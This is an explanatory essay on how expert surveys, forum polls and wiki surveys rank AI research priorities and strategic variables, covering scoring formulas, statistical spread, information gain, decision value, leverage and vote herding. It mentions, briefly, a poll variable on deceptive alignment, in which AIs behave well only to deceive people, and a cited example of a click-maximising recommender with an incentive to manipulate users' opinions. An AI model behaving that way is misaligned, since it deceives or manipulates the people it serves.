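# Surveys and votes that rank research priorities and strategic variables in AI

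## How a poll becomes a ranking

There are many more possible AI research projects than funders, researchers and governments can pay for or carry out. One common way to choose among them is to ask a group of people what matters most and turn their answers into a ranking. The group may be a few dozen specialists who fill in a questionnaire, a panel that answers over several rounds, or any users of a web forum who choose to vote. The rankings are meant for people who allocate money and for newcomers who want to know where their work would do the most good.

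In some fields, a funder could use past results instead of a poll. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, notes that past spending on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis gives a fair idea of how many lives further spending would save. Where progress depends on new techniques, funders have to rely on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Research on AI safety and security mostly depends on new techniques, and much of it aims to prevent disasters that have not happened, so nobody can compare projects by the number of disasters they averted. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) say they asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for a similar reason, because data on many of the risks are limited and the field changes quickly.

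In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) note that several good overviews of technical safety research already existed, but none ranked the options. They worry that without a ranking, money and attention may flow to the most visible labs. Their survey also shows how quickly such a ranking can become outdated. They collected answers between December 2024 and March 2025, and by publication in May they could already point to new problems raised since the survey closed by models that reason at length before answering.

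The shortage of data also makes it hard to tell whether the respondents have good judgment. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, points out that AI experts disagree widely and that their answers change with the wording of the question. Practised forecasters on the site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament about AI progress, according to one analysis, though another analysis, of different AI questions, rated the site's record more highly.

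Some polls rank research areas, meaning lines of work that someone could fund. One example is oversight of AI agents, which involves building automated tools that track what an AI system does while it works on a long task on its own. Another is confidential computing, which uses hardware and software to protect a model's code and data while the model runs.

Other polls rank strategic variables, which are uncertain features of how AI develops on which good plans depend. In *Poll: Which variables are most strategically relevant?*, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021) asked forum users to extend and rank a list of variables, with examples such as when very powerful systems will arrive and whether one organisation or many will control them. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* sorts such variables into technical ones (how hard it will be to make AI systems do what people intend), deployment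 ones (who will build the systems and how they will use them) and governance ones (when and how rules could work). Some variables are more or less fixed and others are open to influence, and Convergence Analysis observes that one actor may be able to change a feature that another has to accept. So "important" can mean that a variable helps predict the outcome, that knowing it would change the plan, or that effort can change it.

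### From list to published order

Every design starts with a list of items. O'Brien and colleagues drew theirs from recent literature, revised it with about 15 experts, tested it in a pilot and ended with 105 research areas in 20 categories, all of them technical. Respondents then proposed 16 more. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima posted five examples and let readers add entries, and the thread grew to 28 answers. How narrowly the items are defined can affect the ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, so that "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", which contains it. Something similar may have happened in the O'Brien survey, where six of the top ten areas concerned better tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, meaning it can do serious harm. A list with one entry for such tests would have given them one place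 in the top ten and left five for other work.

The next step is to choose a criterion. O'Brien and colleagues measured importance by asking how far respondents agreed that solving an area's core problems, and putting the solutions to use, would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they asked how far respondents agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The sum and the deadline affect the ranking. Access control and interface hardening, a branch of security engineering, scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and finished 44th. It might well have placed higher if the question had offered ten times the money over ten years, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their framing disadvantages slow or expensive work.

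The organisers must also choose the respondents and decide who judges which item. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors on papers used as examples of the listed areas, but only 53 took part. Each picked the categories that matched their expertise, so an area's score came largely from people who work on it or near it. This method limits uninformed guesses, but respondents could also favour their own subject, and the team could not check for this because the answers were anonymous.

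Respondents can then rate each item on a scale, rank the items against one another, vote for favourites, state a probability or divide an imaginary budget. Someone using a rating scale can give every item top marks, which a fixed budget prevents. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts spread probabilities over five levels of harm for each risk they assessed, from negligible to catastrophic, and separately picked the three risks that worried them most. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by average severity and eighth by number of picks. The question format may not explain the whole difference, because experts judged severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their top three from all 24.

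Combining the answers into a ranking requires deciding how much each answer counts. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) collected importance ratings from 1 to 5 at a workshop of 14 experts and converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a 5 counted as much as ten 4s.

The last step is to choose which items to include in the published ranking. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every area with fewer than three ratings on either criterion. That removed 29 of the 105, including all the areas listed under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Readers could easily conclude that experts think little of privacy research, when too few experts rated it for it to be included. Gekker and colleagues' table of the most cost-effective priorities omits auditing protocols for AI companies, which had the second-highest score. They list that item only in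 their table of most important priorities, and the eleventh-placed item, background checks for staff with sensitive access, completes the list of ten.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many of these polls borrow their criteria from a framework for choosing between charitable causes, which 80,000 Hours credits to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Importance (or scale) is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability (or solvability) is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little others are already doing about it.

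Neglectedness matters because funding usually has diminishing returns, since people take the best opportunities first. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of cancer, which causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding. That is roughly 12 times as much funding per death.

The reason for multiplying the three becomes clear once each is a fraction, as the forum post *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* sets them out:

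(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, which leaves the thing a funder wants to know. Take an invented problem whose complete solution would save 1,000 lives. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve 5% of it. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, which (assuming returns stay steady over that range) solves 0.5% of the problem and saves five lives. If the world already spent $100 million and everything else stayed the same, the same $1 million would be a 1% increase and would save half a life. Multiplication also means that a tiny value for any one factor drags down the whole result, as it should: an enormous problem that nobody can do anything about is a poor use of money. Adding up raw scores would let sheer size make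 up for hopelessness. (80,000 Hours does add its scores, but they are logarithms, with two points standing for a factor of ten, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying.)

Polls apply this more loosely. O'Brien and colleagues multiply only average importance and average tractability, and call the product "promise". Leaving out neglectedness is defensible because respondents judged what an *additional* $10 million would achieve, and a good answer already depends on how much others are spending. The forum post recommends the same shortcut. The units are a bigger problem, because the numbers being multiplied are degrees of agreement with a statement. A rating of 4 doesn't mean the respondent thinks an area would do twice as much good as one they rated 2. Areas that score well on both measures get a high product, but the product can't be read as harm averted per dollar.

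Gekker and colleagues use all three factors:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven further experts estimated the effort required, which stands in for tractability. The authors counted existing projects by searching public sources, and the "+ 1" is the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit with those already under way. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first on importance alone, with 46.89. A hub of shared security resources scored 8.75, less than a fifth of that. The hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, while the deterrence strategy fell to 0.18. Dividing each importance score by the matching cost-effectiveness score gives the formula's denominator, which is about 4 for the hub and about 260 for the strategy. This gap is far wider than the one in importance,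 so the effort estimates and the count of existing projects determine which of the two ranks higher. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary from the security company that worked on the study, says that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

Even the framework's originators are unsure how much weight tractability deserves. Coefficient Giving now puts much more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to assess over the medium term. A cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. This is difficult for a professional funder to judge even in housing policy, where it has seen the results of its own grants, so a respondent's guess about a young branch of AI research probably needs a wide margin of error.

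### Mean, spread and standard error

The mean of a set of ratings is their sum divided by the number of ratings. It doesn't show how much the raters disagreed, so careful studies also report the spread, usually as a standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical rating is from the mean) or as a variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically change if the researchers surveyed a new sample from the same population. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

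In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, nine people rated the importance of overseeing AI agents. The mean was 4.67 and the variance 0.50, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71 and a standard error of about 0.24. Seven people gave multi-agent security, the protection of systems in which several AI agents interact, a mean of 4.57, with a standard error of about 0.20. The gap of 0.10 is smaller than either standard error, so a different small group of experts could easily have reversed the order. Work on AI architectures that allow mathematical proofs of safety averaged 3.92, close to "agree", but the standard deviation was 1.6, so some of the 12 raters must have answered near the bottom of the scale.

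The scores of the three items rated most important in the security ranking by Gekker and colleagues are just as close, at 46.89, 46.75 and 46.00 on the converted scale. With at most 14 raters, the standard error of the highest score is at least 12.

The standard error can be misleading when very few people rate an area. The top-ranked area in the O'Brien survey, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, has a mean importance of 5 because all three people who rated it gave it a 5. Their answers have no spread, so the calculated standard error is zero, even though three answers are very weak evidence. The standard error also doesn't account for the roughly nine in ten invited researchers who never replied and may have thought differently.

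### The main designs

Most polls of AI research and strategy follow one of six designs, or combine two of them.

| Design | What each respondent does | What the order reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Forum vote | Votes entries up or down, and can often add new ones | Net votes among whoever took part |
| Rating survey | Scores research areas on a fixed scale | Average scores, or a product of averages |
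| Survey of goals and budgets | Rates broad aims or safeguards, or divides a sum of money among them | Average support, or average share of the money |
| Delphi study | Rates items anonymously, sees other experts' answers and reasons, then may revise | Ratings after the final round |
| Conditional forecast | Gives the probability of an outcome if some event happens, and again if it does not | How far learning about the event should shift the forecast |
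| Influence matrix | Scores how strongly each variable acts on each of the others | Total influence that a variable exerts or receives |

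## Importance for predicting and importance for influencing

The 2021 forum poll gave each strategic variable a single score for how much it mattered for predicting and influencing the course of AI, but a variable can matter much more for one than for the other. Someone who knew when very powerful AI would arrive could probably forecast the odds of a disaster much better, yet might be unable to move that date by more than a few weeks. A rule requiring AI companies to report safety incidents might barely change the forecast, but a modest campaign could get it passed.

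### Three measures of importance

Information gain is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome that an answer should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an outcome U that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(U) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the answer is certain. A 20% chance of disaster has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If a forecaster learns whether some variable c is true, the probability of disaster changes and so does the entropy, to H(U|c). Weighting each possible answer by its probability gives the expected entropy after learning c, and

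information gain = H(U) − expected H(U|c)

Dividing the result by H(U) gives a share of the maximum, because no answer can remove more uncertainty than there was. This makes forecasters easier to compare. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at one in a million has almost no uncertainty to remove, so every variable has a tiny information gain in bits for that person. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks forecasting questions by this share and calls the underlying quantity "value of information". The name can be confusing, because decision theorists have used it for a different quantity since the 1960s.

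That other quantity is decision value. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set it out in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He objected that entropy takes no account of consequences. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, then news of either carries the same number of bits. Howard asked what a person should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the answer before the person has to choose:

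decision value = expected result of choosing after learning c − expected result of the best choice made now

For someone acting alone, the value of a clairvoyant's answer can't be negative, since they can always ignore it. The value is zero whenever the same plan is best whatever the answer is. Real research is less reliable than a clairvoyant, so it is worth at most this much.

Howard's own example shows that decision value can be far out of proportion to the amount of uncertainty. A company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs in advance would raise that by 1/96, and learning the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96. The range for the rival's bid is only twice as wide, but the information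 is worth 27 times as much, because a company that knows the rival's bid can choose to win the contract by bidding slightly less.

Leverage is the expected change in the outcome from a feasible effort to move a variable:

leverage = causal effect of c on U × how far effort can shift the probability of c

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates the same two factors to work out when an AI system has an incentive to manipulate something. The thing must be useful to control, and the system must be able to control it. A funder needs both factors too. In one of the paper's examples, a program recommends posts to get as many clicks as possible. Controlling the opinions a user started with would be useful to the program, but its choice of posts can't change them. It can change the opinions the user holds after reading the posts, so it has an incentive to manipulate those.

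### A worked example

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20%. Variable A is whether very powerful AI arrives soon ("short timelines"), and variable B is whether AI companies have to report serious incidents to a regulator. All the numbers here are invented, and for now we assume that the differences in risk associated with these variables are entirely causal.

| | A: short timelines | B: incident reporting |
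|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is true | 50% | 20% |
| Risk of disaster if true | 32% | 16% |
| Risk of disaster if false | 8% | 21% |
| Feasible shift in its probability | 1 point | 30 points |
| Information gain, as a share of the maximum | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Leverage | 0.24 points | 1.5 points |

For A, the entropy is 0.904 bits at a risk of 32% and 0.402 bits at 8%. The average is 0.653 bits, which is 0.069 bits (9.5%) below the starting entropy of 0.722. For B, the two entropies are 0.634 and 0.741 bits. Weighted by 20% and 80%, they average 0.720, so the gain is only about 0.002 bits. The leverage of A is the 24-point difference in risk times a 1-point shift in probability, or 0.24 points of risk. For B, a 5-point difference times a 30-point shift gives 1.5 points.

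A has more than 30 times the information gain of B, but B has about six times the leverage. This reversal depends heavily on the row for feasible shifts. If effort could change the chance of short timelines by more than about six points, A would come first on both measures. People who disagree about whether to campaign for a delay may well agree on every other row.

A funder who can't move timelines still has reason to think about them. Suppose the funder can fund only one of two plans. Plan X cuts the risk of disaster by 4 points if timelines are short and by 1 point if they are long. Plan Y cuts it by 1 point if they are short and by 3 points if they are long. If short and long timelines are equally likely, X cuts the risk by 2.5 points on average and Y by 2, so the funder picks X. A funder who knew the answer would pick X in the short case and Y in the long one, for an average of 3.5 points.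 The decision value of A is therefore 1 point, which comes entirely from switching to Y when timelines are long. That is about four times A's leverage. B's decision value for this choice is zero if incident reporting doesn't change how well X or Y works.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable in the 2027 case. Outreach to school and college students, and support for junior politicians who might later rise, seem more valuable in the 2035 and 2045 cases.

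Forecasts of timelines are far from perfect, though, and a weak one may be worth nothing. In the example, the funder should switch from X to Y only if the probability of short timelines falls below 40%. If a study that is right 80% of the time points to long timelines, the probability of short ones drops to 20% and Y becomes the better plan by one point. On average, that study is worth half a point. A study that is right 60% of the time can lower the probability only to 40%, where the plans are tied. It would reduce the funder's uncertainty about timelines but have no decision value.

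Forecasting A is also less valuable when one of the available plans works well under both short and long timelines. If a third plan cut the risk by 3 points under short timelines and 2.5 under long ones, the funder could choose it now for an average of 2.75, and knowing A would add only 0.75. Forethought thinks many strategies help across a range of timelines, partly because a community of researchers built for short timelines could later turn to other problems.

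The answer also depends on who is deciding. According to Forethought, experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by focusing on short timelines, whereas money for reducing the risk of AI takeover probably does more good on medium ones, which leave time to hire people and build organisations. The note uses "leverage" to mean how much good a strategy would do if a particular scenario came true. This is closer to the entries in the comparison of plans X and Y than to anyone's power to change the scenario.

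The definition of a variable can depend on its intended use. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines the arrival of transformative AI as the point he thinks matters most for planning strategies and careers, because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted. A forecaster interested only in AI capabilities might have chosen a different milestone.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

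The example assumed that the differences in risk were causal. Calculating leverage requires that assumption, but calculating information gain or using a forecast to choose between plans X and Y does not.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain why with two decisions about rain. One policymaker, facing a drought, must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Write X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome (rain) and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

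dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action. An umbrella's benefit depends on how much it rains, so the policymaker needs a forecast of Y. The part in brackets is the benefit from changing the rain, which is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its benefit depends on whether dancing causes rain, which is ∂Y/∂X₀.

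A forecaster helping someone decide whether to take an umbrella can use anything correlated with rain, whatever the reason for the correlation, because only the forecast's accuracy matters. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example in which predicting deaths is useful even without knowing why the patients die or how to save them. Hip and knee replacements are painful, recovery takes months, and the operation is futile if the patient soon dies of something else. Using 3,305 variables from insurance claims made before surgery, they predicted which American Medicare patients would die between one and twelve months after it. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused some of them, and they wanted a pure prediction problem. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile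 procedures a year and free $158 million for people likely to benefit.

The choice between plans X and Y depends partly on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, which neither plan changes. It also depends on how each plan would affect the risk of disaster, which is a causal question. Campaigning for incident reporting makes sense only if reporting itself lowers the risk.

Suppose that reporting rules mostly pass in places where AI companies were already cautious, and that this caution accounts for 4 of the 5 points of difference in risk. A forecaster who learns that the rule exists would still infer lower risk, and the information gain is still 0.3% of the maximum. But the leverage drops from 1.5 points to 0.3, barely more than A's.

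The same doubt applies to A's own 24-point difference. Forethought argues that if each improvement in AI is harder to find, timelines will be longer and progress will also be slower once AI does the research. It expects slower progress to lower the risk of AI takeover by giving people more time to react. Part of the link between long timelines and safety would then come from the difficulty of the research. A moratorium could delay powerful AI without making the research harder, so it might improve safety less than one would expect from comparing short and long timelines.

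The correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. Governments would probably take emergency powers over AI companies only after something had gone badly wrong. A forecaster who learned that they had done so would raise the estimated risk, even if the powers were lowering it. Emergency powers could therefore rank high for information gain, and a reader who treated the correlation as causal would oppose them. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links between events in their study need not be causal. That is reasonable for finding warning signs, but it makes their ranking a poor guide to what to change.

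### Hard cases

A variable that is nearly the same as the outcome will score very well on information gain, because knowing it removes almost all the uncertainty about the outcome. The top question in *Conditional Trees*, about AI causing deaths on a large scale without an effective response, is close to being such a variable. The organisers of the 2021 poll told voters that whether AI will be aligned in the long run shouldn't score highly. Such a question can still be a useful warning if it is answered early enough. It has little use as a target for effort, because preventing the near-disaster is almost as hard as preventing the disaster, and a funder still needs to know how to do it.

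Decision value has a deeper problem when the variable depends on the decision. Before the funder has chosen a plan, a clairvoyant can't simply announce that disaster will happen, because that depends on the plan. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the value of information only for variables that the decision doesn't affect. Timelines meet this condition if the funder can't affect them. Incident reporting doesn't meet it for anyone deciding whether to campaign for it, although a company with no say in the rule could sensibly pay to know whether it is coming.

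A variable that is already almost certain can matter little for predicting an outcome but a lot for influencing it. Daniel Owen's chapter on mapping complex decisions, in Howard and Matheson's collection, describes a firm that is considering whether to expand its factories. Market size affects how many units the firm will sell, but Owen leaves it off the diagram if the manager already knows it, because learning it again wouldn't reduce any uncertainty. This is sensible for prediction but could be a bad mistake for influence, because a variable may be nearly certain only because nobody has tried to change it. For example, a hypothetical treaty has a 2% chance of being signed and would cut the risk of disaster from about 20% to 10%. Its information gain is about 0.15% of the maximum, even lower than B's. If a determined effort could raise the chance of signature to 12%, the treaty's leverage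 would be about 1 percentage point, four times A's.

Knowing two variables together can be worth more than the sum of knowing each alone. In Howard's auction, knowing both the company's costs and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, while the separate values add up to 28/96. A company that knows only the rival's bid will sometimes win a contract on which it loses money. If it also knows its own costs, it can decline such contracts.

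The effect can be much stronger. Suppose one question is whether one organisation or many will control powerful AI, and another is whether safety techniques will be secret or public. The risk is 10% with one organisation and secrecy, or with many organisations and open publication, and 30% in the two mixed cases. If the questions are independent and each has even odds, learning either answer alone leaves the risk at 20%, so each question has zero information gain. Learning both answers removes 6.5% of the uncertainty. A survey that asks about variables one at a time would rank both at the bottom. Leverage has the same weakness, since pushing for openness lowers the risk if many organisations control AI and raises it by the same amount if only one does. Questions that join several conditions can catch some of these combinations, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best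 forecasting questions have this form. But 20 variables already make 190 pairs, so someone has to guess which pairs are worth asking about.

Overlapping variables cause the reverse error, because adding up their scores would count the same knowledge twice. For example, if two items are different ways of asking how soon powerful AI will arrive, both may score highly, even though someone who knows the answer to one would learn little from the other.

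Finally, Howard's clairvoyant serves a single company whose rivals don't react. When others do react, extra information can be harmful. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that decide how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, they earn equal profits. If one firm can see the other's output before choosing, the other firm produces more because it knows its output will be seen, which forces the better-informed firm to cut back and earn less. For governments or AI companies in a race, a decision value calculated as though no one else reacts could be too high, or even have the wrong sign.

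### Asking for each kind of importance separately

Distinctions like these may be too fine for a survey. People asked how "important" timelines are may think of how much the date would change their forecast, how much it would change their career, or how badly they would like to delay it, and they may not know which of these determined their score. Owen's chapter defines an "influence" between two variables as any statistical dependence, causal or not, and he found that this matched how managers already used the word. When they described an influence as strong, the dependence was usually strong too. In one of his examples, a competitor's production cost "influences" a firm's estimate of its own cost because the two factories have similar designs. Owen counts the match with ordinary speech as an advantage of his method, but it also suggests that respondents to a poll meant to measure leverage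 may report statistical dependence instead. His evidence is his experience with a handful of business clients.

Respondents don't need to work with the definitions. They can answer plain questions and leave the arithmetic to the organisers. For information gain, a respondent gives the overall risk of disaster once, and then, for each variable, the probability that it is true and the risk if it is. The organisers can then calculate the risk if the variable is false, which for B is (20% − 0.2 × 16%) ÷ 0.8 = 21%. For leverage, they ask how much the risk would change if a campaign got the rule passed somewhere that would not otherwise have passed it, and how much a stated sum of money would raise the campaign's chance of success. For decision value, they name two plans and ask how well each would work if the variable were true and if it were false. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar division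 of labour, in which forecasters first identify the most informative events and later forecast separately which policies would reduce the risk most and at what cost.

This seems right, but respondents may not distinguish between the two questions. "What if you learned that the rule had passed?" and "what if someone got the rule passed?" sound alike, and a hurried respondent may well give the same number for both. Organisers could test for this by including an item for which the answers ought to differ, such as the emergency powers that governments take after an accident. If most respondents give the same figure to both questions about that item, their estimates of leverage probably measure correlation.

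The other obstacle is the number of estimates required. For 20 variables and one pair of plans, the questions above require 41 estimates for information gain, 40 more for leverage and another 80 for decision value. Few volunteers would make 161 careful estimates, and hardly anyone would in a forum vote. Organisers can shorten the list of variables first, which risks dropping those that matter only in combination, or they can decide which kind of importance they need and ask only about that.

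## Lists ranked by forum and public votes

In January 2021, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima posted a poll on strategic variables in AI to the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and to LessWrong, its more general sister site. They hoped readers would add variables, turn vague ones into questions with definite answers, and judge how much each one mattered. They described the poll as the first step in a larger project.

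The organisers asked readers to post a new answer only if it differed in an important way from the existing ones, and to post a better version of an existing variable as a comment. They welcomed good operationalisations but told readers not to hold back an idea for lack of one. Readers should upvote important variables and strong-upvote very important ones, and could downvote any that seemed unimportant or overrated. "Important" meant important for "predicting and influencing how AI goes", and the organisers gave long-run alignment as an example of a question that shouldn't score highly.

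The table shows nine of the 28 answers. The right-hand column gives the order on LessWrong about a month after the poll opened. This order appears to follow the scores there.

| Variable | Question | Points on the Alignment Forum | Place on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | How much harder is it to build an aligned AI than an unaligned one? | 12 | 1 |
| One or many controllers | Will one organisation control transformative AI, or many? | 4 | 2 |
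| Risk awareness | Will most of the relevant people believe that AI threatens humanity's survival? | 5 | 4 |
| Value symmetry | Will AI be equally useful for promoting different values? | 5 | 6 |
| Deceptive alignment | Will AIs behave well only in order to deceive people? | 4 | 8 |
| Timelines | When will AI start to transform the world? | 3 | 15 |
| Takeoff speed | Will the transition to very powerful AI be fast or slow? | 2 | 16 |
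| Unusual hardware | Will powerful AI need special chips to run well? | 1 | 17 |
| Public access | Will the public be able to use transformative AI? | 0 | 28 |

The alignment tax won by a wide margin. Nabeshima argued that people have less reason to build an unaligned AI if the tax is low, so lowering it is one way to improve the odds. Timelines, the first of the organisers' five examples, came 15th with 3 points.

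Second place differs between the two sites. The number of controllers ranked above risk awareness on LessWrong but below it on the Alignment Forum. A question about whether data, computing power or new ideas will hold AI back ranked third on LessWrong but doesn't appear on the Alignment Forum, where answers by non-members are shown only if a member promotes them. The organisers wrote 11 of the 13 answers that do appear there, so Alignment Forum readers were mostly voting on the organisers' own answers.

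### What a net score hides

The weight of a vote on LessWrong depends on the voter's karma, the total points other users have given their posts and comments. On one version of the scale, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote counts for one point from a newcomer, five from someone with 500 karma, seven from someone with 2,500, and at most 16. The Alignment Forum counts karma separately, and the weights may have been different in 2021, but on this scale the alignment tax's 12 points could have come from twelve people casting one-point votes or from two casting strong votes worth seven and five. The user with the seven-point vote could also have lifted risk awareness into a tie for first place.

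Supporters say weighted votes stop a rush of new users from swamping the site, make fake accounts less useful and give more say to people with good judgement. Critics object that an insider can have 16 times the voting power of a newcomer, and that the system relies on people not overusing strong votes. For a poll on AI strategy, karma seems at best a rough guide to judgement, since people can earn it by writing well about other subjects.

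A net score also hides disagreement. One user was surprised by a downvote on the question about one or many controllers, which had seemed "uncontroversially important". The user guessed that voters might care more about lowering the alignment tax than about organising people to pay it, and that lowering the tax works the same way however many organisations there are. After a strong upvote came in, the user concluded that the variable was controversial. That may be right, but one downvote and one strong upvote are enough to explain what the user saw. The final score of 4 points doesn't show whether a few people mildly approved or several people disagreed sharply.

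Voters also meant different things by importance. Steve Byrnes proposed the variable about unusual hardware, which ranges from powerful AI running well on ordinary chips to its running a trillion times faster on a quantum computer that only one company can build. In the second case, governments would have some hope of controlling who runs it, at least for a couple of years. Another user found the variable interesting but "too predictable", and offered to bet that special hardware would give less than a tenfold speed-up over what other major AI companies use. Byrnes replied that he had given it little thought, and put the chance of an overwhelming quantum advantage below 5%.

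"Too predictable" is an objection about information gain, and it can be correct even if the unlikely outcome would matter a lot for policy. Elsewhere in the thread, Kokotajlo argued from decision value, saying that building AI that bargains well matters more if many organisations will control AI. Nabeshima's argument for the alignment tax was about leverage. The poll combined votes cast for all these reasons into a single number.

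Voters who agreed on what "important" meant might still have been judging different questions. Kokotajlo's entry defined timelines in three ways: when "crazy AI stuff" starts, when the first AI appears that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when AI could first push the world past a point of no return. These dates could be years apart, and an upvote doesn't show which one the voter cared about.

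The instruction to downvote "overrated" variables also makes votes depend on an answer's current score. A reader who thought the alignment tax was the most important entry, but worth only 8 points, could reasonably downvote it at 12 points and would have upvoted it a week earlier, when it had 3. Because each answer had only one score, an upvote could simply mean that the answer was well written. LessWrong later added a separate vote for agreement, which would have helped a little.

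### Votes that follow other votes

Early entries have more time to collect votes, and a high score can attract more votes because forums usually show popular items first. The second effect is hard to measure by watching a forum, since an entry with many early votes may just be better. MIT News reports that Sinan Aral, a researcher at MIT, gave this difficulty as the reason for running an experiment.

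Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment he and two colleagues ran on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave each of 101,281 comments a single random vote, up or down. Because they assigned the votes at random, later differences in the comments' scores couldn't be due to quality.

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that a fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely. If 5% of readers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 6.6% would do so after the fake vote. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no matching effect, because other users tended to correct them. Taylor's blog post about the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), describes the result as path dependence, meaning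 that an item's final score depends partly on which early votes it happened to get.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts had found something similar in 2006 with an online music market. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others joined one of eight groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The hits were bigger in those groups and differed from group to group. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

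Neither experiment involved researchers voting on their own subject, and people who have thought about AI strategy for years may be harder to sway than people browsing the news. Still, a 25% boost is too small to explain why the alignment tax had more than twice the Alignment Forum points of any other entry in the 2021 ranking. Below it, 11 of the other 12 entries scored between 1 and 5, so an early vote could easily have changed their order. The variable about one or many controllers also fits Muchnik and colleagues' finding that users correct downvotes, although the comment expressing surprise may have prompted the correction.

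### Choosing between two items at a time

Wiki surveys avoid some of these problems while keeping the list open. Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, describe a survey with one question and a growing pool of answers. A website shows each respondent two answers at random, and the respondent picks one or clicks "I can't decide". Respondents can continue through as many pairs as they like. They can also submit their own answers, which join the pool if the organiser approves them. Salganik and Levy built a free website for such surveys, All Our Ideas, and by 2015 people had used it to create about 6,000 of them.

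Respondents vote on one screen and see the results on another, which limits herding. They can't choose which pairs of answers they see, so moving a favourite up the list takes many votes. They also can't call everything very important, because each vote picks one answer over another.

The result is a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that an answer would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent. Write θⱼᵢ for how much respondent j values answer i. The score is then

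score of i = 100 × average of Φ(θⱼᵢ − θⱼₖ)

where the average covers every respondent j and every rival answer k. The function Φ turns a difference in value into a probability of winning. It gives 50% if the respondent values both answers equally and 84% if the difference is 1.

A wiki survey has to estimate most of people's opinions of the ideas. New York's city government used one in 2010 and 2011 to collect ideas for a greener city, and 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses. The final 269 ideas make 36,046 possible pairs, so there was less than one response per pair on average, and a typical person judged only a small fraction of the ideas. The statistical model estimates the missing opinions from other people's choices. It assumes that opinions of each idea follow a bell curve, which could be wrong for an idea that people either love or hate. Such an idea can also get the same middling score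 as one that nobody feels strongly about, so the scores hide disagreement much as net votes do.

Late entries are less of a problem in a wiki survey than on a forum. An earlier version of *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes a "catch up" rule that favours pairs with few votes. A pair with no votes is normally ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine.

### A public vote on AI risks

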